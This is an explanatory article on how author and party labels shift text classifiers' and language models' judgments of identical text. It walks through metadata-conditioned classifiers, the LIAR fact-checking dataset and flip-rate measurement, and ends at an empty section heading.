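# When a political or author label changes how a text classifier judges the same words

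## How a classifier comes to read a label as well as a text

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts every email into "spam" or "not spam". Other classifiers sort reviews into positive and negative, or flag hateful posts for a moderator. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, date one standard method to 1961, when Maron devised it to file documents by subject.

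Many classifiers receive information about the writer along with the text, such as a name, a party, a nationality, or perhaps just the word "partisan". This information is an author label, and engineers who supply it with the text are conditioning the classifier on it. Machine-learning papers often use "label" for the classifier's answer too, but here that answer is called the class. With conditioning, changing the label can change the class even when the text stays the same, an effect that is easier to demonstrate than to judge.

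### Scores first, then a class

Most classifiers compute a score for every class and then pick the class with the highest. Kim, Amplayo and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical Metadata Representation for Customized Text Classification*, describe a typical neural version. The program condenses the text into a list of numbers, *d*. It multiplies *d* by a table of weights, *W*, and adds a constant, *b*, for each class:

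scores = *W* · *d* + *b*

Training adjusts the weights and constants until the program does as well as it can on example texts whose right class is known. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 1.0 for "positive" and 0.2 for "negative" become 69% and 31%. Scores of 1.0 and 0.9 become 52% and 48%. The answer is "positive" both times, but in the second case a very small change in the scores could reverse it.

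A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can classify text by completing a sentence, because it gives a probability to every possible next word. In an example on course slides from Vassar (2025), the prompt asks for the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan" and stops at a colon, and the model continues with "positive". Researchers who want scores as well as an answer can take the model's scores for only the permitted answers and use softmax to convert them into probabilities.

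### Three routes for the label

Kim and colleagues made the author label a trained input with its own weights. Each label gets a list of numbers, *c*, which training adjusts like everything else, and the program joins *c* to *d* before the final step. The sum then splits into parts:

scores = *W*₁ · *d* + *W*₂ · *c* + *b*

The middle term depends only on the label, so a given author adds the same amount to the score for "positive" in every text. On Yelp reviews, this simple version, with the reviewer and the business as labels, raised accuracy from 63.7% to 66.3%. More elaborate designs use category-specific weights to let the label change how the words themselves count. This is useful for a sentence like "The food is very sweet", which is praise from a customer who likes sweet food and a complaint from one who doesn't.

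The second route is to write the label in front of the text, which requires no change to the model's design. Beelen and van Strien (2022), in *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better*, trained small language models on nineteenth-century British newspapers, starting each fragment with a tag such as "liberal [POL]" or the year of publication. The model treats the tag as more words and learns during training what usually goes with it. In one test, they hid the bracketed word in a phrase about "[her] Majesty's" communications with Lord Derby and had the model fill the gap. The most likely word was "her" when the tag was 1860, during Victoria's reign, and "his" when it was 1810.

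The third route is a statement in an LLM's prompt, which doesn't require the user to train the model. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had LLMs vote "for" or "against" thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. One run named no party, and the others attributed the same motions to each party in the chamber in turn. Most of the models became less supportive when a motion was attributed to a right-conservative or far-right party. The models were voting on the motions rather than describing them, but choosing between "for" and "against" works the same way as two-class classification.

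A prompt can also introduce politics without an author label, by giving the model a political role or by stating the politics of the person asking. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, instructed LLMs to answer as, for example, a left-libertarian or a right-authoritarian, and then had them detect hate speech. The roles had a modest effect on the probability of "hate", even though they greatly shifted the models' positions on a political questionnaire. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, five of six models moved from left of centre to right of centre on the same questions. These experiments test how a model imitates a role or adapts its answers to the asker, whereas changing the author label tests how it treats someone else's words.

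### Why training for accuracy favours the label

Training rewards right answers and has no rule about where they should come from. If the label helps to predict the class, the label gets weight. How much help it can give is clear from Cao and Drinkall (2024), in *Language Models Learn Metadata*, who used 33,311 speeches from the UK Parliament. The task was to predict whether the speaker went on to vote for the motion under debate. The author label was the speaker's party, which the classifiers received along with the party of whoever had proposed the motion. Cao and Drinkall tried a version of each route:

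| What the classifier received | Accuracy, random test speeches | Accuracy, later debates only |
|---|---|---|
| Parties alone, no text | 80% | 73% |
| Text alone | 75% | 64% |
| Text, joined to a probability calculated from the parties | 83% | 77% |
| Text with the parties written in front | 86% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, text alone in the prompt | 66% | 66% |
| GPT-4o, text and parties in the prompt | 71% | 71% |

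The first row comes from little more than a table of how often members of one party had backed motions from another. It uses none of the words in the speech, yet it beats the trained classifier that uses only those words. The right-hand column is the stricter test, because its classifiers were trained only on debates up to November 2015 and so could not have learned from other speeches on the same motion. Everything except GPT-4o does worse there, but adding party to the text still improves the result by 12 points. GPT-4o was not trained on these votes, so any use it made of the party names presumably came from its general training.

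Not every label helps this much. When Beelen and van Strien trained classifiers to recognise a newspaper's politics, the version without tags scored 82.8% on a random sample of fragments and the best version with tags scored 83.3%. A label helps a lot when a class's base rate, meaning its share of the texts that carry a given label, is much higher under one label than under another.

### A worked example

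Suppose a classifier sorts politicians' messages into two classes, "support" (offering support to somebody) and "personal". "Support" makes up 30% of messages with label A and 60% of those with label B. In Jurafsky and Martin's account, the classifier multiplies each class's base rate by the likelihood, which is the probability of the message's wording given that class, and picks the class with the larger product.

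When a message's wording fits both classes equally well, the likelihoods cancel and only the base rates for its label determine the class. Under label A, the base rates are 30% for "support" and 70% for "personal", so the classifier assigns "personal". Under label B, the base rate for "support" is 60%, so it assigns "support" to the same message.

Now take a message whose wording is four times as likely in a "personal" message as in a "support" one. Under label A, the products are 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 for "support" and 0.70 × 4 = 2.80 for "personal", so the probability of "support" is about 10%. Under label B, they are 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 and 0.40 × 4 = 1.60, so it is about 27%. Changing the label from A to B nearly triples the probability of "support", but the final class is "personal" both times, so anyone who looked only at the class would miss the label's effect.

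The general pattern is easiest to see in odds. Going from label A to label B moves the odds of "support" from 30:70 to 60:40, a factor of 3.5, and it does so for every message. That is enough to change the class only when the wording leaves the matter fairly open. Here the class changes if the wording is anything from 1.5 times likelier under "personal" to about 2.3 times likelier under "support". Outside that band the words win. (In the language of scores, a factor of 3.5 in the odds is a fixed 1.25 added to the gap between the two classes, which is just what the separate label term in the first route can supply.)

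The example assumes that "support" messages use the same words whichever label they carry, and real ones may not. LLMs may also not follow the arithmetic exactly. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied a different influence, a user objecting to the model's answer, over about 760,000 replays. As expected, the effect was several times larger on items near the point where a model would switch answers. But items on which the model was certain still accounted for about half of the total effect in the most affected cases.

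### Counting the changes

To measure a label's effect, a researcher needs a matched pair, which is two inputs with identical wording and different author labels. A pair flips if the classifier assigns its two inputs different classes, and the flip rate is the share of matched pairs that flip, in either direction. Researchers often add a blind condition, in which the classifier sees the text with no author label, as Chen and colleagues did when they named no party. Without a blind condition, a researcher who finds a difference between labels A and B can't tell whether A shifted the answer one way, B shifted it the other way, or both.

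A flip may be unfair because two authors who wrote the same words get different answers. But the label may carry real information about what the words mean, and standards of fairness differ on whether that justifies the different answers.

Some studies report a net shift instead: the change in the share of texts that get one particular class. The two figures can be far apart. Here are ten texts, each classified under both labels:

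| Texts | Class under label A | Class under label B | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | support | personal | 2 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | support | support | 0 |
| 6, 7 and 8 | personal | support | 3 |
| 9 and 10 | personal | personal | 0 |

The classifier marks five of the ten texts as "support" under label A and six under label B, a net shift of 10 percentage points. But five texts flipped, so the flip rate is 50%. If *u* is the share of texts that move into a class and *v* the share that move out, the net shift is *u* − *v*, while the flip rate is at least *u* + *v*. (With more than two classes it can be higher, because some texts move between classes that the net shift does not track.) The size of a net shift is therefore only a lower bound on the flip rate, and the net shift can be zero even if every text flipped.

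Chen and colleagues' Entity Bias Index measures a net shift. They score each motion +1 if naming the party turned "against" into "for", −1 for the reverse and 0 for no change, then average the scores, so opposite flips cancel. Their description of Aguila-7B, a model built for Spanish, suggests that this happens in practice. They report both a small positive bias and a moderate negative bias toward the same parties, a pattern that can only appear if one counts the two directions separately.

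A label that only shifts the base rate, as in the worked example, pushes every text the same way, so the net shift equals the flip rate. Flips in both directions need another explanation. The label may have changed how the words count, just as "very sweet" is praise from the customer with the sweet tooth but a complaint from one without, while "hardly sweet at all" changes from complaint to praise.

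The flips may also have nothing to do with the label, because LLMs sometimes return different answers to exactly the same input. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives two causes. The usual way of generating text picks the next word partly at random. The scores behind that pick also vary, because a provider processes each request in a batch with other people's and may send it to a different chip the next time. Chen and colleagues switched off the random picking, which removes the first cause but not the second. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this second kind of variation and found it negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Those middle cases are also the ones where a change of base rate can change the answer, so noise and label effects tend to occur in the same texts. Researchers can measure this noise by submitting identical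 inputs more than once. If 4% of texts change class on identical inputs, a flip rate of 5% between two labels is weak evidence that the label had any effect.

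## A classifier of politicians' messages told "neutral" or "partisan"

In 2019 Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to sort politicians' social media posts by purpose. It was the same kind of program as their Yelp classifier, which used reviewers and businesses as labels. One post sent Christmas wishes "from my family to yours" and thanked the first responders and military personnel who had to work through the season. The classifier assigned this greeting to the class "personal" when the post was labeled "neutral" and to "support" when it was labeled "partisan".

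Few engineers would build such a classifier today, because an LLM can do the job from a one-line instruction. But this older design has separate weights for the labels, so researchers can write down exactly how a label affects the answer, which is much harder with an LLM.

### The posts

The posts come from CrowdFlower, a company that gave small tasks to paid contributors online. Sharma and Bhatt (2026), in *Clear Messages, Ambiguous Audiences*, describe the collection as 5,000 posts by 505 US legislators in 2013 and 2014, half from Twitter and half from Facebook. Each post belongs to one of nine classes. The class definitions below follow Karpouzis, Kaperonis and Skarpelos (2022), in *Identification of Common Trends in Political Speech in Social Media*, and each class's share of the posts comes from Sharma and Bhatt.

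| Class | What it covers | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| policy | political policy | 28.2% |
| personal | sympathy, support, condolences, personal opinions | 23.4% |
| support | political support | 18.4% |
| information | news in government or the wider US | 12.9% |
| media | dealings with the media | 5.5% |
| attack | attacks on another politician | 3.4% |
| constituency | the politician's constituency | 3.0% |
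| mobilization | appeals to supporters to act | 2.6% |
| other | everything else | 2.4% |

Kim and colleagues trained the classifier on 4,500 of the posts and tested it on the remaining 500. They gave it each post's text and four kinds of metadata: the politician's identity, the platform, the intended audience (national or the politician's own constituency) and what the dataset calls "bias" (neutral or partisan). The metadata has 511 possible labels, 505 of which identify politicians.

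### Five places for a label to act

The classifier is a BiLSTM, a type of neural network that was common before LLMs. It first turns each word into an embedding, a list of 300 numbers. An encoder then processes the post in both directions and produces a new list for each word that takes its neighbours into account. An attention step gives each word a share of importance and adds up the new lists in those proportions to produce *d*, a summary of the whole post. Finally, the classifier multiplies *d* by the weight matrix *W* and adds the constants *b*.

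A label can act at any of these steps. Kim and colleagues built a version of the classifier for each, and they list them from the last step back to the first:

- **The constants, or bias vector.** ("Bias" is the mathematical term for a fixed starting amount and has nothing to do with politics here.) A politician who mostly posts personal messages can start with a higher score for "personal".
- **The final weight matrix.** The same summary *d* produces different scores under different labels.
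- **Attention.** The label changes which words matter most. If a research paper's label is language processing, "language" and "text" should count for more than "biology".
- **The encoder.** The label changes what the network retains as it moves along. In "deep learning for political message classification", a politics label should make it hold on to "political message" when it reaches "classification".
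- **The word embeddings.** The label changes the numbers for single words, which helps with a reviewer who uses "terribly" as praise.

With four labels on every post, the first version adds four extra sets of constants:

scores = *W* · *d* + *b*(politician) + *b*(platform) + *b*(audience) + *b*(partisanship) + *b*

This amounts to the same thing as joining the label's numbers to *d*, the simple design that worked well on Yelp. The second version replaces the single matrix with one for each label:

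scores = *W*(politician) · *d* + *W*(platform) · *d* + *W*(audience) · *d* + *W*(partisanship) · *d* + *b*

Changing "neutral" to "partisan" and nothing else shifts the scores in the first version by *b*(partisan) − *b*(neutral), whatever the text. In the second version, it shifts them by (*W*(partisan) − *W*(neutral)) · *d*, which depends on the text.

### Close calls and confident answers

A bias vector changes the classification only when the scores are close, just as a change in base rate does. Suppose, with invented scores, that going from "neutral" to "partisan" raises the score for "support" by 1.0 relative to "personal". A greeting on which "personal" led by 0.5 would now be classified as "support". A post about a daughter's graduation on which "personal" led by 2.5 would stay "personal", and no post could change from "support" to "personal".

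A label-specific matrix has no such limit. Suppose *d* consists of just two numbers, *d*₁ for family language and *d*₂ for language that thanks or praises people. (The real summary has 64 numbers, and none of them has so tidy a meaning.) Let the matrices be:

- under "neutral", personal = *d*₁ + 2*d*₂ and support = 0.5*d*₁ + 0.5*d*₂
- under "partisan", personal = *d*₁ + 0.5*d*₂ and support = 0.5*d*₁ + 2*d*₂

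The classifier counts family language the same way under both labels. It counts thanks mostly towards "personal" if the post is labelled neutral and mostly towards "support" if it is labelled partisan.

| Post (*d*₁, *d*₂) | "Neutral": personal, support | "Partisan": personal, support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting full of thanks (1, 2) | 5.0, 1.5 | 2.0, 4.5 | personal → support |
| Family news, no thanks (2, 0) | 2.0, 1.0 | 2.0, 1.0 | no change at all |
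| Family news with a complaint (1, −1) | −1.0, 0.0 | 0.5, −1.5 | support → personal |

In the first row, the classifier goes from 97% sure of "personal" to 92% sure of "support". The second post's result doesn't change, and the third flips in the opposite direction, so reporting only the net shift would hide both flips. Someone who tested only borderline posts, assuming confident answers are safe, would miss a flip like the first one.

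### Why separate weights failed, and what basis vectors do instead

The second version was less accurate than a classifier with no metadata (40.04% against 40.30%), even though in theory it can do more than the first version.

The number of weights may explain this. Each label-specific matrix needs 576, one for every pairing of nine classes with 64 numbers, so 511 labels need about 294,000. The average politician has only nine posts in the training data from which to learn 576 weights. Kim and colleagues add that labels are hard to learn about because the only clue to a label is the class of the posts that carry it, whereas the words around a word give clues to its meaning.

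Their remedy was to stop giving each label a matrix of its own. The classifier learns a handful of shared matrices, the basis vectors, and each combination of labels gets a blend of them. The number that worked best was usually between two and four. The blending goes as follows:

1. Each of the post's four labels has a list of 16 numbers. The classifier joins the four lists into one list of 64, the query *q*.
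2. Each basis vector has a list of the same length, its key *k*. Multiplying *q* and *k* number by number and adding up the results gives a match score, *z* = *q* · *k*.
3. Softmax turns the match scores into shares, written γ, that add up to 1.
4. The classifier multiplies each basis vector by its share and adds them together. The sum is the matrix for this post: *W*(labels) = γ₁*B*₁ + γ₂*B*₂ + …

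Suppose a weight is 2.0 in the first of two basis matrices and 0.4 in the second. Under "neutral", the match scores are 2.2 and 0, which softmax turns into shares of 90% and 10%, so the weight is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.84. Under "partisan", the match scores are 0 and 1.4, the shares are 20% and 80%, and the weight drops to 0.72. Training learns the two matrices and the short lists of numbers, so it never has to learn a whole matrix for a politician with nine posts. The same method works for the constants, attention, encoder and embeddings.

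Because of blending, the same change of label could flip the classification of the holiday greeting for one politician and not for another. The partisanship label supplies only 16 of the query's 64 numbers, and the politician, platform and audience supply the rest. In the example above, changing "neutral" to "partisan" divided the odds of the first matrix by 36, from 9 to 1 down to 1 to 4. If the first matrix already makes up 99.9% of the blend for a politician's posts, dividing its odds by 36 still leaves its share at 96.5%, so the weights hardly change. Kim and colleagues don't say which politician, platform and audience accompanied the greeting. They also don't say which of their five versions produced the flip, but they discuss it as an effect on the meaning of the whole document, which suggests the final step.

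### Eight messages in 500

The accuracy figures for the political posts are close together:

| Where the labels act | Separate weights for each label | Basis vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (text only) | 40.30% | n/a |
| Bias vector | 40.57% | 40.92% |
| Final weight matrix | 40.04% | 41.89% |
| Attention | 40.93% | 41.73% |
| Encoder | 40.26% | 41.42% |
| Word embeddings | 40.84% | 41.58% |

A program that always answered "policy" would get about 28% right, or 141 messages in 500, if the test messages resemble the whole collection. The text alone brings that to about 201. The best use of all four kinds of metadata brings it to about 209. So the labels are worth eight messages in 500, and the classifier still gets most of its answers wrong. (40.30% of 500 is 201.5 messages, so the published figures are presumably averages over several runs.)

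Eight messages is weak evidence, because an accuracy of around 40% on 500 messages has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, or 11 messages. Comparing the two classifiers message by message would be more precise, but that requires the number of messages that only one of them got right, which Kim and colleagues don't report. Their significance tests compare basis vectors with separate weights, not with the text-only classifier. Still, the pattern is consistent, since all five basis versions beat the text-only classifier.

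Even if the gain is real, it comes from four kinds of metadata together, and the politician's identity could account for all of it. Kim and colleagues suspected that labels with only two values, such as neutral/partisan, might not vary enough to be useful.

Like a net shift, the small gain in accuracy doesn't show the flip rate, because the eight messages are the difference between gains and losses. Adding the metadata may have corrected eight answers and spoiled none, or it may have corrected 60 and spoiled 52, which would mean 112 changed verdicts for the same improvement.

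### A language paper filed under cryptography

Kim and colleagues give a second example, from a classifier that predicts whether a research paper was accepted or rejected. Its input is the paper's abstract, labeled with the paper's authors and its research area, given as a subject code from the preprint server arXiv. The abstract in the example reports a comparison of 19 neural network designs for tasks such as debating and question answering, in which a program must classify one passage in the context of another. The classifier predicted "accept" when the code was cs.CL (computation and language) or cs.IR (information retrieval), but "reject" when it was cs.CR (cryptography and security).

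This is a better experiment than the greeting because the middle label shows that not every change of label changes the class. Kim and colleagues explain the result by relatedness, since information retrieval is close to language processing and cryptography isn't. That is plausible, and if so the flip may be sensible, because a cryptography venue has good reason to turn down a paper on debating. But it's also possible that papers with the code cs.CR had a lower base rate of acceptance in the training data, in which case the label would count against any borderline abstract, whatever its subject. One abstract can't separate these explanations, but testing a cryptography abstract under the same labels could. It should do better under cs.CR than under cs.CL if relatedness matters, and worse if the base rate is the cause.

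Metadata helped more here than with the politicians. Accuracy rose from 61.70% to 66.15% at best, or 89 more correct answers on 2,000 test papers. Some of that gain may come from the authors' names, of which the dataset has about 48,000. In a footnote, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers are discouraged from using names, to keep reviews fair. They defend the experiment by saying that names predict well and that such predictions have other uses, such as deciding which papers to read.

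The footnote separates two questions, since an author's name can be good evidence of whether reviewers accepted a paper even if a reviewer ought to ignore it. Experiments on grading put the same writing under different names. A reader choosing what to read is in a different position from a reviewer, because nobody has a right to that reader's attention. Still, if enough readers relied on a tool that used authors' names, papers by unknown authors would go unread, which would also be unfair.

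### Two examples and no flip rate

Both flips, which Kim and colleagues picked as illustrations, show that their method can change an answer when a label changes. But the paper doesn't report how many of the 500 test messages change class between "neutral" and "partisan", or in which direction, so the greeting could be a rare case or a common one.

The missing experiment is simple. It would classify each test message twice, once with each label, keeping the politician, platform and audience fixed, and count the flips into and out of every class. The random variation that affects LLMs would hardly matter, because a trained network of this type gives practically the same answer to the same input every time. Retraining would matter more, because a network that starts from different random weights ends up with different final weights. In a classifier that is wrong on 58% of messages, many answers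 are probably close calls that a second training run would reverse even with the same label. A fair count would therefore average over several trained copies.

### Who decided that a post was partisan

Kim and colleagues attribute the change in the greeting's classification to its writer's politics. They say a politician with a neutral bias who posts a Christmas greeting is conveying a personal message, while one who favours a party is offering support to workers away from their families. This explanation treats "partisan" as a fact about the politician, like party membership.

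Other users of the dataset describe the label differently. According to Sharma and Bhatt, human coders judged each message's type, its intended audience, and whether it was neutral or partisan. Karpouzis and colleagues also list partisanship among the human annotations, with the options "neutral/bipartisan" and "biased/partisan". Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets, has a version that treats partisanship, audience and message type as three separate classification tasks, each with the text as its input. The label doesn't name a party, so *Machine Learning Project*, a student project by Sexton, Wong and Kim, had to merge in a second dataset to predict each politician's party from the same posts.

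The partisanship label is someone's judgment of a single post, so one politician can have seven neutral posts and three partisan ones. Of the four kinds of metadata, only the politician and the platform exist independently of the wording. Audience and partisanship are judgments about the message, as is the class that the classifier predicts.

The label "partisan" is evidence about what a post means, so a classifier that changes its answer when it sees the label is not necessarily prejudiced against the speaker. Suppose a program that sorts remarks into positive and negative receives "What a lovely evening" with a reader's note that the remark is sarcastic. Its answer should change from positive to negative, because the note helps explain the words. "Partisan" is a note of the same kind. During training it came with posts that a reader had found one-sided, and those posts presumably contained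 something one-sided. There is some evidence that their wording differs. Among posts with strong sentiment, Karpouzis and colleagues counted 0.7 distinct emotional words per neutral post and 0.3 per partisan post.

The dataset has one partisanship value for the greeting. Kim and colleagues don't say which, but one version in the matched pair must combine the greeting with a value it doesn't have in the data. If the coder chose "neutral", as seems likely for a Christmas message, then the "partisan" label wrongly indicates that a reader found the words one-sided. The label then contradicts the text, and the classifier wasn't trained on such contradictions. Its output is therefore little evidence of how it would treat a greeting from a politician who really is partisan.

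The dataset's definitions also make the direction of the flip less surprising. They put messages of sympathy and support under "personal" and reserve "support" for political support. Offering support to people who work over Christmas, which is how Kim and colleagues read the second answer, would therefore count as "personal" too. A reader who has marked a post as partisan is presumably more likely to call it political support than a personal note. If so, a classifier that has learned this association will lean towards "support" when given the label "partisan". Kim and colleagues don't report how often each class occurs under each label, which would show whether the association exists.

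A label that comes from reading the text also has a practical drawback. Someone has to read each new post to assign the label, and that person could just as easily pick the class. Kim and colleagues mention that a program could predict missing metadata, but warn that the predictions may be wrong and the gain in accuracy may disappear. Some of the eight extra messages may therefore depend on labels that a working system wouldn't have.

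The coders' judgments of partisanship may be less reliable than the reported agreement suggests. Sharma and Bhatt report near-universal agreement, with a mean score of 0.994, where 1 means that every coder gave the same answer. But as they point out, a post with a single coder automatically scores 1, and only 159 of the 5,000 posts had two or more usable judgments. A mean of 0.9939 over 5,000 posts is a total shortfall of about 30 points. A split between two coders lowers a post's score by at most half a point, so coders must have disagreed on at least 60 of the 159 posts, or about 38%. Those posts may have been unusually hard, but the disagreement still suggests that another coder would have given many of the other posts the opposite label.

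This partly justifies swapping the label. A reasonable reader could label a borderline post either "neutral" or "partisan", so both versions in the matched pair are realistic, and it is a problem if the classifier's verdict depends on which coder happened to see the post. But that problem is noisy data, not bias for or against a kind of politician. A Christmas greeting is also unlikely to be a borderline case.

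An experiment on how a classifier treats politicians needs a label that would stay the same if the politician had written something else. Party affiliation, which Sexton, Wong and Kim added to these posts, meets that requirement. Their own classifier correctly guessed the party from the words alone 63% of the time, with terms such as "Obamacare" indicating Republicans, so some posts would still seem odd with one of the two party labels. But a Democrat or a Republican could have written the holiday greeting word for word, so both versions in that matched pair are plausible.

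## Judging whether a statement is true when the speaker's party is given

*Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) presents LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 claims from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, mostly from 2007 to 2016. PolitiFact's journalists choose claims by politicians and other public sources, research them, and publish a rating with an explanation. Most claims in LIAR come with the speaker's party. Republicans made 5,687 of them and Democrats 4,150. Most of the rest, such as Facebook posts, have no party.

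A classifier has to predict one of six ratings: true, mostly true, half true, barely true, false, and "pants on fire" for claims that are both false and ridiculous. This is hard from the words alone. Nancy Pelosi, for example, claimed that the health care law would bring cheaper insurance and better care to everybody. PolitiFact rated this false because a study that her own staff cited suggested some people would pay more. The average statement is about 18 words long and comes with no such evidence, so one way to try to help the classifier is to give it the speaker's name, job, home state, party and past ratings.

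### What the labels added in 2017

Wang trained a neural network on the text alone, and then a version that also received one or more kinds of metadata. He reported accuracy on two sets of statements that the program hadn't trained on, a validation set for adjusting its settings and a test set for the final score:

| What the classifier received | Validation (1,284 statements) | Test (1,283 statements) |
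|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always the most common class) | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| Text alone | 26.0% | 27.0% |
| Text and party | 25.9% | 24.8% |
| Text and speaker's name | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| Text and job | 27.0% | 25.8% |
| Text and home state | 24.6% | 25.6% |
| Text and past record | 24.6% | 24.1% |
| Text and all metadata | 24.7% | 27.4% |

These results give little support to Wang's conclusion that metadata brings significant improvements. With all the metadata added, the classifier judged about five more test statements correctly than it did from the text alone, and the standard error is about 16 statements. On the validation set, it judged about 17 fewer correctly. No single kind of metadata helped on the test set, including the statement's subject and the setting in which the speaker made it, which are not shown in the table.

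The figures also don't show that including party hurt performance. The text-only network had 128 pattern detectors for each of three phrase lengths, while the version with metadata had only 10 per length. The second network probably extracted less information from the text, and Wang doesn't report how it performed without metadata, so party's own effect is unknown.

### A past record that may contain the answer

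The past record counts the speaker's ratings in each class except "true". Mitt Romney's is 19 "pants on fire", 32 "false", 34 "barely true", 58 "half true" and 33 "mostly true". Wang warns that these totals include the statement under test, so anyone who uses them must first subtract its rating. Otherwise, a speaker whose only statement in the collection is rated "half true" has a record of a single "half true", which reveals the answer.

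One published example seems to contradict this. *Assessing the Effectiveness of GPT-3 in Detecting False Political Statements* (Buchholz, 2023) prints the entry for a Texas politician whose claim PolitiFact rated "false", but the politician's record shows one "half true" and no "false". Either the record leaves out the current rating, or someone swapped two column names and the single count is the "false" rating the model is supposed to predict.

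Subtraction may not be enough, either. If all of Romney's statements carry the same totals, after subtraction the second number is 31 for the "false" ones and 32 for the others. A classifier that also knows the speaker's name could learn to identify the "false" statements from that difference. A record built only from earlier ratings would avoid both problems.

Wang's result shows no sign of a leak, since adding the past record lowered accuracy. But in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) mention earlier research in which the past record improved accuracy significantly while most other metadata did not. Readers would need to know how the researchers built the record before crediting such a gain to the speaker's reputation.

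### Four LLMs with and without the party

In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) studied how LLMs exaggerate the parties' positions and ran a side experiment on LIAR. They kept only the statements by Democrats and Republicans that PolitiFact had rated plain "true" or "false", which left 3,547. They asked four LLMs, all from 2023 or earlier, to answer 1 for true and 0 for false. They gave each model the statement alone, with the speaker's party, with the speaker's name, and with both.

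In the table, accuracy is the share of answered statements that the model judged correctly. A false positive is presumably a false statement that the model called true, since 1 stood for "true". The false-positive figures are also shares of all answered statements, not just the false ones.

| Model and prompt | Answered | Accuracy, Democrats | Accuracy, Republicans | False positives, Democrats | False positives, Republicans |
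|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, statement alone | 73% | 48.2% | 60.2% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| with party | 4% | 73.9% | 57.1% | 0% | 0.8% |
| with name | 53% | 47.7% | 52.3% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| with both | 15% | 46.2% | 51.2% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-3.5, statement alone | 100% | 62.5% | 65.8% | 12.9% | 15.8% |
| with party | 100% | 60.9% | 58.9% | 19.2% | 25.5% |
| with name | 100% | 61.1% | 63.2% | 15.1% | 18.3% |
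| with both | 100% | 61.0% | 60.6% | 17.4% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4, statement alone | 100% | 63.2% | 70.7% | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| with party | 98% | 66.1% | 71.9% | 11.9% | 10.7% |
| with name | 99% | 68.3% | 72.1% | 15.1% | 14.7% |
| with both | 100% | 67.2% | 71.9% | 13.9% | 12.6% |
| Gemini, statement alone | 94% | 60.3% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 21.5% |
| with party | 95% | 61.5% | 62.7% | 22.9% | 23.5% |
| with name | 97% | 62.6% | 63.5% | 27.9% | 25.8% |
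| with both | 97% | 62.6% | 61.0% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Llama 2's results changed the most. When the prompt included the speaker's party, its accuracy on Democrats' statements rose from 48.2% to 73.9%, while its accuracy on Republicans' statements fell from 60.2% to 57.1%. Jeoung and colleagues cite this as an example of a discrepancy between the parties. Overall accuracy rose from 55.1% to 60.0%, which on its own would suggest a modest improvement for both parties.

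But with the party given, Llama 2 answered only 23 of the 1,440 Democratic statements and got 17 right. Without the party, it answered about 1,096 and got about 528 right. The 23 may have been easy ones, so the jump to 73.9% is weak evidence of how the model treats Democrats. The label's main effect was to stop the model from answering. If "no answer" counts as a class of its own, naming the party changed the model's response to at least 69% of the statements.

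Gemini is a less dramatic example of how an overall figure can hide a difference between the parties. Its overall accuracy was 62.2% whether or not the speaker's party was given, but accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Democrats and fell by 0.9 points for Republicans. These changes are small and could be noise. Much larger ones would cancel in the same way, because overall accuracy is an average of the two parties' figures, weighted by how many statements each has.

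### A label that raised belief in both parties

GPT-3.5 is the best case to study because it answered almost everything. Adding the party label lowered its accuracy by 6.9 points on Republicans' statements and by only 1.6 points on Democrats'. At first sight, the label seems to have biased the model against Republicans.

The false positives suggest something else. PolitiFact had rated 807 of the Democratic statements true and 633 false, against 808 and 1,299 of the Republican ones. Together with the accuracy figures, that is enough to work out how often GPT-3.5 answered "true" to each kind of statement:

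| Statements | Called true, statement alone | Called true, with party |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats', rated true | 56% | 64% |
| Republicans', rated true | 52% | 59% |
| Democrats', rated false | 29% | 44% |
| Republicans', rated false | 26% | 41% |

The label made GPT-3.5 more willing to believe a statement, and by nearly the same amount for both parties. Accuracy fell further for Republicans because 62% of their statements in this collection were rated false, against 44% for Democrats. Extra belief is costly when most of the statements are false. (Some standards of fairness compare such error rates directly, so it matters whether the difference comes from the model or from the mix of statements.)

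As with the politicians' messages, the change in accuracy is only the difference between gains and losses. Here the false positives give a minimum for each, and with only two classes, every changed answer is either a gain or a loss. On Democrats' statements, GPT-3.5 called about 90 more false statements true, which are losses, and about 67 more true statements true, which are gains. The difference of 23 statements is the 1.6-point drop in accuracy, while the sum of 157 means that at least 11% of the answers changed. For Republicans' statements, at least 12% changed. Both figures are minimums because some answers may have changed in the opposite direction and cancelled out others.

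It isn't clear why naming either party would make a statement more believable. The label may indicate that a real politician made the statement, which rules out rumours and made-up test sentences. A neutral attribution such as "a politician said", which names a source without describing it, could test this. If it increased belief by the same amount, the party itself would have little to do with the effect. GPT-4 was also more likely to answer "true" when given the party, and even more likely when given the speaker's name.

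Jeoung and colleagues compared each statement without a label to the same statement labeled with the speaker's true party. They never presented a Republican's statement as a Democrat's, so their results can't show what would happen if the party changed. They describe the experiment as preliminary and say it doesn't establish that stereotypes cause the differences.

Answering "true" for every Democrat and "false" for every Republican, without reading the statements, gets 59.4% of these statements right. GPT-3.5 got 59.7% when its prompt included the speaker's party. The crude party rule does better than always answering "false", which gets 54.5%, but it only works if the collection fairly represents what the two parties say.

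### Which statements PolitiFact checks

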